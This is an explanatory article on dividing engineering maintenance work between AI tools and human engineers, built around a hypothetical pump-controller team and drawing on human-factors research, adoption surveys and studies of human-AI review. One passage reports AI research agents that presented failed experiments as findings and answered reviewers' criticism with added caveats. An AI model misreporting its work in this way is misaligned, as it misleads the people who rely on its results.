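# Dividing engineering work between automated analysis and human judgement

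## What the tools do in an engineering team and what people still do

Much of an engineering team's work is changing products that already exist. Someone reports a fault, an engineer works out the cause and designs a correction, a colleague reviews it, and a named person approves it before it reaches customers. Software has long stored the documents and run the tests. Newer programs, which use machine learning to find patterns in large numbers of examples, can also read a fault report in ordinary language, suggest a cause and comment on a proposed design. Teams therefore have to decide which parts of the work to hand over. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this kind of decision for decades.

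A tool here is software, usually built on machine learning, that keeps records, runs tests or drafts an analysis for the team. An AI agent is a tool that carries out several steps by itself, such as editing files and then testing them.

In a hypothetical example, eight engineers maintain an industrial pump's controller, the small computer that starts and stops the motor and monitors the flow of liquid. They handle 200 design changes a month, 10 of which contain a serious defect, meaning one that could wreck a pump or injure somebody.

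### One design change, from fault report to approval

A chemical plant complains that one of its pumps stopped itself four times in a week, always during an early-morning start-up. The tool gives the complaint a number, attaches the controller's log for those days and finds two older reports with the same alarm code. It also uses trace links, which are recorded connections between a requirement and the design, code or test that meets it, to find the requirement behind the alarm. This requirement says that the controller must stop the motor when no liquid is flowing, because the shaft seal overheats if it runs dry. An engineer reads all this and decides that the complaint justifies a change.

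The tool then drafts a first analysis, a list of findings, causes or hazards that nobody has reviewed yet. It lists a failing flow sensor, a partly blocked inlet and cold liquid that is slow to start moving as possible causes, and ranks the sensor first. The engineer phones the plant and learns that it switched to a thicker liquid in October. Nobody had recorded the change, so the tool could not have found it.

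The controller stops the motor after five seconds without enough flow, but on a cold morning the liquid is thicker and takes six or seven seconds to flow fast enough. The engineer raises the limit to twelve seconds only at start-up and only below 5 °C, because a permanent increase would weaken the protection all year. The design decision is hers whether she writes the code herself or has an AI agent write it.

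Next the tool runs the tests on a simulated pump and compares each outcome with its acceptance criterion, the written statement of what counts as a correct result. Every test passes. The tool also drafts a first analysis of the change and flags one hazard, that the motor would run dry for twelve seconds on a cold morning with an empty inlet. The reviewer, a second engineer, has to check whether this is true. He opens the data sheet for the seal, finds that the longest safe dry run is ten seconds, and concludes that the defect is real. The tests had missed it because none combined cold with an empty inlet. The designer cuts the limit to eight seconds, the reviewer asks for a test of the missing case, and the tool runs all the tests again.

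The responsible engineer, the named person who answers for the work, comes last. She reads the change, the flag, the reviewer's finding and the new test result, then signs her approval. The tool stores the approval and links the new test to the requirement.

In this team, the tool keeps records, runs tests and does the first analysis, while people design, review and approve. The technology doesn't require this exact division. The tool could also have picked the new limit, and an AI agent could have installed it on the customer's pumps overnight.

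### Four stages at which automation can act

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes such choices by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. (The paper's terms are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation.) Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high, so a team can automate one almost completely and leave another almost untouched. For the pump controller, the two ends of the range look roughly like this.

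| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An engineer searches the log | The tool collects the log, older reports and the linked requirement by itself |
| Analysing it | The tool plots the flow readings and an engineer interprets them | The tool ranks the causes and flags hazards in the change |
| Choosing | An engineer sets the new limit | The tool sets the limit and an engineer may overrule it |
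| Acting | An engineer installs the new code | An AI agent installs it as soon as the tests pass |

The pump team sits in the right-hand column for the first two rows and in the left-hand column for the last two. Running the tests fits best under gathering information. It resembles acting, but it changes nothing on a customer's pump and produces results for someone to interpret.

Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload, their situation awareness (their grasp of what the system is doing), their complacency and the decay of their skills. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action came second. They chose this order because they started from the view that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The pump engineer who no longer searches logs, for example,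 now checks a ranked list of causes that she did not draw up.

Some researchers doubt that models of this type help designers much. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of complex industrial processes, report that over twenty years of realistic simulator studies such models were of little use in predicting how well people performed. The paper they cite for this was still in preparation when they wrote, so the claim rests on their own summary. Still, process control is close to work on pumps, and the objection suggests that a team can use the four stages to describe what it has automated but has to measure whether the arrangement works.

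### Misses, false alarms, recall and precision

Suppose the tool flags 15 of the 200 changes as defective in one month. Reviewers eventually determine which of the 200 are actually defective, giving the following count.

| | Serious defect | No serious defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the change | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Tool does not flag it | 1 | 184 | 185 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The six flags on sound changes are false alarms, which are reports of defects that don't exist. The one defective change without a flag is a miss, which is a real defect that the tool, or in other cases the reviewer, does not report.

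Recall is the share of real defects that the tool finds: 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

Precision is the share of reported defects that are real: 9 / (9 + 6) = 60%.

Low recall lets defects reach customers, and low precision wastes reviewers' time on false alarms, which here make up two in every five flags. A team needs both numbers because it is easy to improve one by making the other worse. A tool that flagged all 200 changes would have 100% recall but only 5% precision.

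The share of correct verdicts is much less informative. The tool judges 193 of 200 changes correctly, or 96.5%, but a tool that never flagged anything would judge 190 correctly, or 95%, and find no defects. When defects are rare, as they are in most mature products, this share is high almost regardless of what the tool does.

If a tool finds 9 of 10 defects and an engineer working alone finds 8, their recall is 90% and 80%. If the engineer's eight include the defect the tool misses, together they find all ten. Otherwise, they find only nine. A team cannot tell from the separate recall figures which is the case.

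Even this range assumes that the engineer searches as thoroughly and with as open a mind with the tool's list on the screen as without it. Automation bias and anchoring are two known reasons to doubt this. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias might approve the tenth defective change because the tool didn't flag it, or rework a sound design because of a false alarm. Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see, whether from a tool or a colleague, to influence their later judgement. An engineer who has read "failing flow sensor" at the top of a list may spend the morning testing the sensor and never phone the plant.

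### How far the tools had spread by late 2026

Data on the use of AI tools is good for software development but limited for other kinds of engineering. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its yearly survey since 2023. *A look back before we look forward* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 44% of respondents used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of these respondents, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents and 17.2% used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

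That would put overall use at about 83%, a small rise on the year before, but the two years are only roughly comparable. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow reworded the question in 2026, from tools in the "development process" to tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work". Respondents also choose to take part, and regular visitors to the site are the most likely to see the invitation.

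JetBrains, which sells programming software and AI agents, reports higher numbers. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) estimates, from a survey of more than 15,000 people between May and July 2026, that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, employment, familiarity with its products and other factors, which corrects for some of the bias in who answers, but the figures still need caution because the company sells in the market it surveyed. Google also sells such tools, and its *How are developers using AI?* (2025) needs the same caution. Google described 65% of those it surveyed as "heavily relying" on AI, but more than half of that group had chosen the answer "a moderate amount".

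People still supervise the agents they use. *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. Most of these people therefore keep some control over the last of the four stages. In the larger 2026 survey, only 6.6% of respondents trusted AI with important decisions, while nearly half trusted it where they could verify its work, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), a Japanese news report.

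The poll also provides rare data on industries closer to the pump team's. Daily use of agents was 38% in manufacturing and 17% in energy, compared with 44% in software development. These figures are rough because the 1,100 respondents were spread over thirteen listed industries, an average of fewer than ninety each. The manufacturing figure also includes anyone at a manufacturing firm who answered the poll, and many of them were presumably programmers.

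The pump team leaves review to people, but review is changing too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of 2,590 respondents, 93% had seen an automated reviewer comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Among the 322 who compared their reviewing now with their reviewing before AI-assisted programming, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The company gives its staff unusually wide access to AI, and only about 9% of those invited took part, so the percentages may not apply to a firm that makes pumps.

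### Three outcomes by which to judge a division of work

The first outcome is the number of errors caught, and people's impressions are a weak guide to it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of those asked thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. But of those asked about subtly incorrect code, 40% said they saw it more often than before AI-assisted programming and 26% said they saw it less often. Neither result is a count of defects, so a team needs figures like the pump team's recall and precision.

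The second is accountability. After a failure, a named person must be able to explain why the change went ahead. Accountability can weaken even where a person formally submits every change. In the same survey, 49% of respondents said that authors who could not explain or justify their own changes had become more common, and 26% said they had become less common.

The third is the skill of the staff, since engineers who no longer analyse faults themselves may lose the ability to notice when the tool is wrong. Newman and colleagues found that 62% of respondents felt their review exchanges now offered less opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed.

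The pump team's figures show that error counts alone cannot settle how to divide the work. If its engineers review only the 15 changes a month that the tool flags, and judge them all correctly, one defective change a month reaches customers, compared with two when an engineer reviews all 200 without the tool. The team also saves most of its reviewing time. However, the responsible engineer then answers for 185 changes a month that no reviewer has read, and her colleagues practise their judgement on 15 changes a month instead of 200.

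## Deciding which tasks go to the tool

The pump team's tool finds more defects than an engineer working alone, but the team needs more than that to decide which tasks to hand over. The team can list the tasks, test the tool and an engineer separately on past cases, and then score each task by the consequences of a wrong result.

### Listing, measuring and scoring

The list has to divide the work into smaller tasks than "review" or "testing". Reviewing a change, for example, involves looking for possible hazards, checking each one against a data sheet and concluding that nothing else is wrong. A tool may do one of these well and another badly. The easiest way to make the list is to follow two or three recent changes from fault report to installation and write down every point at which somebody produced a result that somebody else used.

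To compare the tool with an engineer, the team takes past changes whose outcomes it knows. It runs the tool on them without help, and gives the same changes to an engineer who has never worked on them and cannot see the tool's answers. Both should have only the records that existed on the day of the original change, because a later repair report would reveal the outcome. The team then calculates recall and precision for the tool and the engineer.

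One month of cases is too few to judge a tool. A tool with a true recall of 80%, no better than the pump team's engineer, would still find at least nine of the month's ten serious defects about 38% of the time. Over a year, it would find 108 or more of the team's 120 defects less than 1% of the time. A team with fewer defects can add planted errors, which are known defects put into the work on purpose.

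Each task then gets a score from 0 to 2 on four questions, with higher scores favouring the tool.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily can someone check the result? | Only by redoing the work | By redoing part of it | By a quick test or by looking something up |
| What does a miss cost? | A wrecked pump or an injury | Rework, or a delay for the customer | A little of the team's time |
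| Can the team undo the result? | No | Yes, with some work | Yes, at once |
| Where is the knowledge the task needs? | Mostly outside the records | Partly outside them | In the records |

If a task scores six points or more, the tool does it and an engineer checks a sample of the results. With four or five, the tool drafts and an engineer decides each case. With three or fewer, an engineer does the task. Two rules override the score. If a miss could wreck a pump or injure somebody, the tool may work alone only where the result is quick to check. If nobody can undo the result, a person takes the final step. For tasks that go to the tool, the team can also set a confidence threshold, using an answer without review if its stated probability of being right is above the threshold and sending the rest to a person.

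The cut-offs are conventions, not based on experiments, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. The scores are useful mainly because two engineers who disagree about a task can see which question they disagree on.

Checking the tool's answers needs the most care, because one answer can be easy to check and another hard. A reviewer can check a flagged dry-running hazard against the seal's data sheet within minutes, but when the tool flags nothing, he can only confirm that by searching the change again himself. The pump team therefore lists flagging hazards and clearing a change as separate tasks.

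### Fitts's list and the objections to it

Comparing people with machines task by task goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* to plan research for American air traffic control. They listed eleven abilities in which they thought either people or machines were better. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, repeating routine work, storing information briefly, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

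Read literally, the list gives each task to whichever side does it better, but Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. They were right to, since machine learning is now mainly used to recognise patterns, and the pump team's tool recalls an old fault report more reliably than any of the eight engineers. The comparison is still worth making, but a team has to make it with its own tool and cases, and repeat it when the tool changes.

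Fitts and his co-authors also thought that people are extremely poor monitors of machines. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in its foreword that readers might dispute this and that experiments could settle it. This matters for the scoring procedure because every task the tool does alone leaves an engineer with some monitoring to do.

In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that to the extent a person is comparable to a machine, a machine can replace the person, so a designer who keeps comparing them will end up designing people out. He wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary.

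Dekker and Woods (2002) go further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that dividing tasks by who does them better cannot work, because automation changes people's practice and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The pump team, for example, now has to dismiss six false alarms a month, a task that was not on any list because the tool created it. Dekker and Woods thought it more pressing to ask how people and automation can get along.

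This is a good argument for revisiting an allocation, but a weaker one against allocating at all, since somebody still has to decide whether an AI agent may install code on a customer's pump. Some months after handing a task over, the team therefore repeats the first step, listing its tasks again and scoring the new ones.

### Combinations compared with either side alone

When the tool and the engineer are each good at a task, giving it to both has had mixed results in the largest collection of experiments on the question. This meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, pools 1,955 effect sizes from experiments in 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images.

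An effect size here is a difference in performance that no longer depends on the unit of measurement. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overestimate the difference. With N participants in total, J is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), or 0.98 for 40 people.

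The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Suppose engineers each search the pump team's ten defective changes and find eight on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A g of 0.53 would raise that average by about 0.8, to 8.8. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer with the tool would do better than about 70% of engineers without it.

Allocation depends on how the combination of human and AI compares with whichever does better alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, which supplied 171 effect sizes, the combinations did worse on average than the better of the two (g = −0.35). If the tool is the better one and finds nine defects alone, the combination would find about 8.5. The two pooled figures come from different sets of experiments, so they need not agree for any one team.

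The same three researchers had done a similar analysis by hand two years earlier. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, not generative | Generative only |
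| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also allow comparison with the AI alone |
| Combination against people alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals overlap, so the table is not good evidence that combinations have become worse. The more informative finding is that almost entirely different studies, of a different kind of AI, produced the same pattern. The negative result also held when the researchers removed the experiments that fitted the model worst, although it shrank to −0.20.

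In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

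By this account the pump team is in the less promising position for finding defects, because its tool finds them better than its engineers do. An engineer who decides every case after reading the tool's verdict may overrule some correct verdicts. But the experiments measured only performance on the task. The pump team needs a person to answer for each change, so it cannot use the tool alone. For such a team, the gain over people working alone is the more relevant figure.

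It may be better to split a task between people and AI. In the 2026 edition, experiments that divided the labour, for instance by giving each side different sub-tasks, had better results than those that did not, both relative to people alone (p = 0.005) and relative to the better of people or AI alone (p = 0.031). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if dividing the labour had no effect.

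Vaccaro and colleagues call this link exploratory, for good reasons. No one assigned the experiments at random to split or shared work, so those with split work may also have had easier tasks or more capable participants. The researchers analysed each feature separately, so they cannot distinguish its influence from that of the others. They also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and among twenty features that make no difference, one on average will fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The usual simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 would fail with only two tests.

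Such associations can also change from one set of studies to the next. AI explanations made no detectable difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with better results relative to people working alone. Only three experiments in the 2024 edition assigned sub-tasks in advance. Their pooled g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with either a loss or a large gain.

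Another reservation about the 2026 figures is that AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, from a different developer, found no wrong averages or sample sizes in another 30 papers, but its designers acknowledge that different models may make similar errors. The evidence is good enough for a team to try splitting a task when that takes little effort, but not to predict how much the team will benefit.

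### What each side contributes to a review

Splitting a task sensibly depends on knowing what the tool and the person would each add. Code review gives the best data, because programmers leave a written record of every comment and what happened next. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each started by a person or an AI agent.

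More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed improvements to the code or pointed out defects. People made such comments too, but they also asked what the change was for. These questions made up 31% of their comments on code by other people and 17% on code by agents. In another 4–6% of their comments, people shared knowledge about the project, such as a convention or the new name of a component. The agents seldom asked such questions or shared such knowledge.

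Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 specific code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of the 88,011 that agents suggested. Each group therefore contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions, but developers had more agent suggestions to read. For each agent suggestion they adopted, they passed over about five others, compared with less than one for suggestions from people.

Not every rejected suggestion was a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 rejected agent suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the comment may well have pointed to a real problem. The sample leaves out suggestions that nobody answered, and at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after their first comment. The 56.5% for people also has a weakness, because comments from a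 person's account may include AI-written text.

Counting adopted suggestions does not show whether automated tools and human reviewers find the same problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) examined 447 improvements that human reviewers had requested. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, review the same code changes. It made about 2.4 times as many comments as the human reviewers but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised. The researchers checked a sample of its additional comments and found that about 40% pointed to something meaningful.

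The 10% figure is probably a poor guide to current tools. The 40% figure should stay relevant for longer, since it shows that human reviewers had missed real problems. Crupi and colleagues concluded that such a tool works as an additional check but saves no reviewing time, because people still have to do their own review and then judge the tool's comments. To save time, a team has to decide which of its own work the tool's list can replace, and stop doing that work.

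For the pump team, the results on comment types support asking where the relevant knowledge is. Nobody had recorded the plant's switch to a thicker liquid, and a reviewer who asks why a limit is changing is more likely to uncover it than a tool that proposes better code.

### Doing the work and judging it

A different kind of test also supports asking the question about checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine learning papers, one to each agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful computers for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

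The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The human graders mostly criticised the agents' judgement. The agents began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too early and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned to explore approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five. Automated reviews of the agents' drafts had already raised many of the same faults, but they listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and did not change their approach.

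Checking that an experiment ran is quick, because the program either finishes or crashes, but there is no such test for whether the experiment was worth running. The same contrast appears on a smaller scale in the pump team's work. The tool can simulate a start-up with any limit the engineer gives it, but simulating the original liquid would not have shown her that she needed to phone the plant.

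The evidence is thin. It is limited to two papers, and the graders knew that an AI agent had written the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat on one of the papers, with a different model and surrounding software, produced nearly all the same failures. Engineering maintenance is less open-ended than research, so the pump team's tool will probably fail less often at judgement than these agents did.

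Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the outcome. Of the eleven who answered the question about engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. If people who study AI for a living misjudge which part of a job the tool will manage, an engineering team should test the tool on past cases rather than rely on its own guess.

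### The tasks that remain

It is uncertain how much of engineering a tool could take over altogether. In *WIP*, a 2026 work-in-progress paper, Olivero-Araya, Artiles and colleagues sorted the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for engineering occupations by their likely relation to AI. They judged that software could plausibly do only a small share of these tasks with little human involvement, and those were mostly routine. More often, they expected software to do part of the analysis while an engineer interpreted it, or to support work that still depended on human judgement and coordination.

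The paper gives no percentages, and it describes official task lists, not observed work. Tasks created by AI, such as overseeing it, hardly appeared, which Olivero-Araya and colleagues attribute to descriptions that lag behind practice. A team that builds its list from job descriptions will therefore probably leave out these tasks, which are the new ones Dekker and Woods had in mind.

The new tasks may also be less pleasant, since checking a tool's output can be duller than producing one's own. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (November 2026) examined how much weight people give to workers' enjoyment when they assign tasks. They recruited 800 people online to play managers and assign tasks to either an AI system or a human worker. Participants knew how accurate the AI and the worker were, and how much the worker would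 enjoy the task compared with the alternative. The study did not measure whether workers enjoy the tasks left to them.

On average, participants would give up one point of accuracy for about 3.5 points of the worker's enjoyment, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The figure was 3.0 for tasks described as low-stakes and 6.1 for high-stakes ones. In the first experiment, participants gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant task than to granting a pleasant one. The pump team's tool has a recall of 90% and its engineer 80%, so at the high-stakes rate a typical participant would give the task to the engineer only if the difference in enjoyment were at least about 61 points.

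Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Nearly all of them shifted more sharply with the stakes than people did, and at high stakes five never let enjoyment outweigh accuracy. A manager who asks a chatbot to divide the work may therefore get a division that colleagues would not have chosen. The participants were playing a role and their choices affected no real workers, so the numbers are a rough guide at best. The idea still transfers easily, and where a task scores four or five and a miss would do little harm, the team can let the engineers' preferences decide.

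### An allocation for the pump team

The table applies the procedure to ten of the pump team's tasks. The scores are in the same order as the questions: checking, consequences of a miss, reversibility, and knowledge in the records.

| Task | Score | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a fault report and finding older ones like it | 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 | Tool | An engineer can open the older report and see whether it matches |
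| Running the existing tests | 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Tool | A miss could be serious, but anyone can run a test again |
| Flagging possible hazards in a change | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Tool | A data sheet usually settles a flag, and an engineer still has to clear the change |
| Suggesting causes of a fault | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 | Tool drafts, engineer decides | The log holds only part of the story, and following a wrong cause can waste a morning |
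| Writing the code for an agreed change | 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4 | AI agent drafts, engineer decides | Tests catch some mistakes, and the engineer can discard a bad draft |
| Asking the plant what has changed | 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | Engineer | The answer is in no record, and nobody can look up whether it is complete |
| Choosing the new limit | 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Engineer | The choice weighs seal damage against failed starts, and later work builds on it |
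| Judging the flags and clearing the change | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Second engineer | Confirming that nothing is missing means searching again |
| Approving the change | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Responsible engineer | Somebody has to be able to explain afterwards why the change went ahead |
| Installing the code on a customer's pump | 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3 | Engineer | Reinstalling the old code does not repair a seal that has run dry |

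## Keeping the records of requirements, faults and changes

The pump team had its tool file fault reports because an engineer can easily see whether an older report matches a new one. The tool also suggests trace links and could send each fault report to the engineer responsible for the affected part of the controller. For all these tasks, the tool uses text to predict which records belong together, so the team has to decide which predictions to accept unread.

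Many teams still keep these records by hand. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (Sadik, Joublin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 student teams in a European competition for robotic rovers and found that most tracked the rules in spreadsheets they updated themselves. In a study of 55 practitioners cited in *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026), 80% named cost as the main obstacle to tracing requirements. Links between requirements and code also go out of date, since any of the pump team's 200 changes a month can leave a link pointing to code that no longer meets its requirement.

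### How a tool proposes trace links

In the older method, the tool compares the texts, ranks the pairs by similarity and drops those that score below a chosen threshold. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) traces the method's use for linking code with documentation back to a 2002 paper.

To compare two texts, the tool drops common words such as "the" and gives each remaining word a weight:

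weight = number of times the word occurs in the text × log₂(N / n)

N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rarer words weigh more, and a word that occurs in every text weighs nothing. Suppose the pump team has 64 requirements and tests. "Motor" occurs in 32 of them and weighs log₂(64/32) = 1. "Stop" and "start" occur in 16 each and weigh 2, while "seal", "dry" and "keypad" occur in 4 each and weigh 4.

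The tool then multiplies the two weights of each word that the texts share, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two texts' lengths. The length of a text is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for identical ones. The requirement "Stop the motor if the seal is dry" has a length of √(4 + 1 + 16 + 16) = 6.08, and three tests score against it as follows.

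| Test | Shared words | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the motor dry | motor, dry | (1 × 1 + 4 × 4) / (6.08 × 4.58) | 0.61 |
| Stop the motor from the keypad | stop, motor | (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (6.08 × 4.58) | 0.18 |
| Run with an empty inlet | none | 0 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.3, the tool proposes only the top one. It correctly leaves out the keypad test but misses the empty inlet, which is the same danger described in different words. Kong's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods*, lists synonyms, misspellings and abbreviations among the reasons such methods do badly on some texts.

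A lower cutoff includes more of the real links but makes the list much longer. One of Kong's collections pairs 18 requirements for web-archiving software with 89 more detailed ones. Of the 1,602 possible pairs, 55 are real links. The list that contained all 55 also contained 1,480 false ones, so using it saved only 67 comparisons.

### What happened when students corrected the links

A team that has to vouch for its links will want an engineer to correct the tool's list. Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and Hayes tested whether these corrections improve the list, using 26 students at two American universities, and published the first results in 2010. Cuddeback's master's thesis, *Automated Requirements Traceability* (2010), raised the number of participants to 33, and *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) raised it to 84.

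All 84 students worked on the same small program, which formats Java code and came with 32 requirements and 17 tests. The researchers had agreed beforehand on the 23 correct links. They gave each student a list of proposed links with a recall and precision they had chosen. Students had about an hour to remove the wrong links and add the missing ones; 46 used tracing software and 38 worked on paper.

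The researchers combined precision and recall into one figure that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

With 60% precision and 90% recall on defects, the pump team's tool would have an F2 of 82%. The table gives the students' averages, and "low" means below 50%. The starting values are calculated from the final values and the changes that Dekhtyar and colleagues published.

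| Starting list | Students | F2 at the start | F2 at the end | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 28.8% | 64.3% | +35.5 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 51.4% | 57.7% | +6.3 |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 40.0% | 51.1% | +11.1 |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 72.1% | 65.1% | −7.0 |

Students improved the poorest lists a great deal and made the best ones slightly worse. Those who began with the best lists finished level with those who began with the worst, and the differences between the four final accuracy figures could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Dekhtyar and colleagues concluded that a less accurate starting list leads to better performance, but these results show only that it leads to more improvement. The simplest explanation is that the students brought every list to roughly the accuracy they could reach by themselves. No one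 ended with exactly the 23 correct links, although each link was found by at least one student.

Experience, confidence and the choice between software and paper made no detectable difference. The only other factor that seemed to matter was how many of the proposed links a student claimed to have checked. The 14 who said they had checked nearly all of them rejected many correct links, so their final recall averaged 45%, against 65% for the 62 who said they had checked fewer. This may be a coincidence, because the researchers ran 66 tests, covering eleven such factors and six outcomes. Four tests were significant, all for this factor, and about three would be expected to look significant by chance.

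Kong examined the activity logs of 13 of these students. One received 18 links, 16 of them correct, and returned 33, only 12 of them correct. Two others received seven links each, soon ran out of links to check and looked for more. Because they added many wrong links, Kong argued that tools should not offer too short a list. But these two also added 10 and 13 correct links, and their F2 rose from 25% to 63% and from 30% to 74%.

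Kong also observed that students who struggled over a link often decided wrongly. This is a weak reason to distrust long deliberation, though it has since been used as one. About a quarter of the decisions took 30 seconds or more, and about three quarters of those were correct. A confusing requirement would also make a decision both slow and unreliable, and hurrying the student would not help then.

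Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018), in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, acknowledged that the logs were too few for statistical significance. They also tested a remedy for second-guessing, software that warned students when they took unusually long over a link or went back to change a decision. Average recall was 96% for the nine students who had the warnings and 78% for the five who did not. However, the groups had started out equal in size, so more students without warnings had failed to finish. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since everyone started from the same list and the group with the lower recall had added more correct links on average. The pump team can reasonably treat a slow decision as a sign that a link needs a second opinion, but it has no good evidence for discouraging slow decisions.

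These experiments are old, and they tested students working for an hour on a small program, not engineers who know their product. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people tend to make things worse when the AI is better than they are. Before asking an engineer to correct all the tool's links, the team should compare the engineer with the tool on a sample. If the tool is better, the engineer's time is best spent on links that score close to the cutoff and on requirements for which the tool found no test.

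### Language models and links inside the code

Language models can relate "empty inlet" to "dry" because they have learned from large amounts of text how people use the words. Schlathölter describes a language-model method by Niu and colleagues for links between a car's stakeholder requirements and its system requirements. The method judged whether links were valid with 98.87% accuracy on industrial data.

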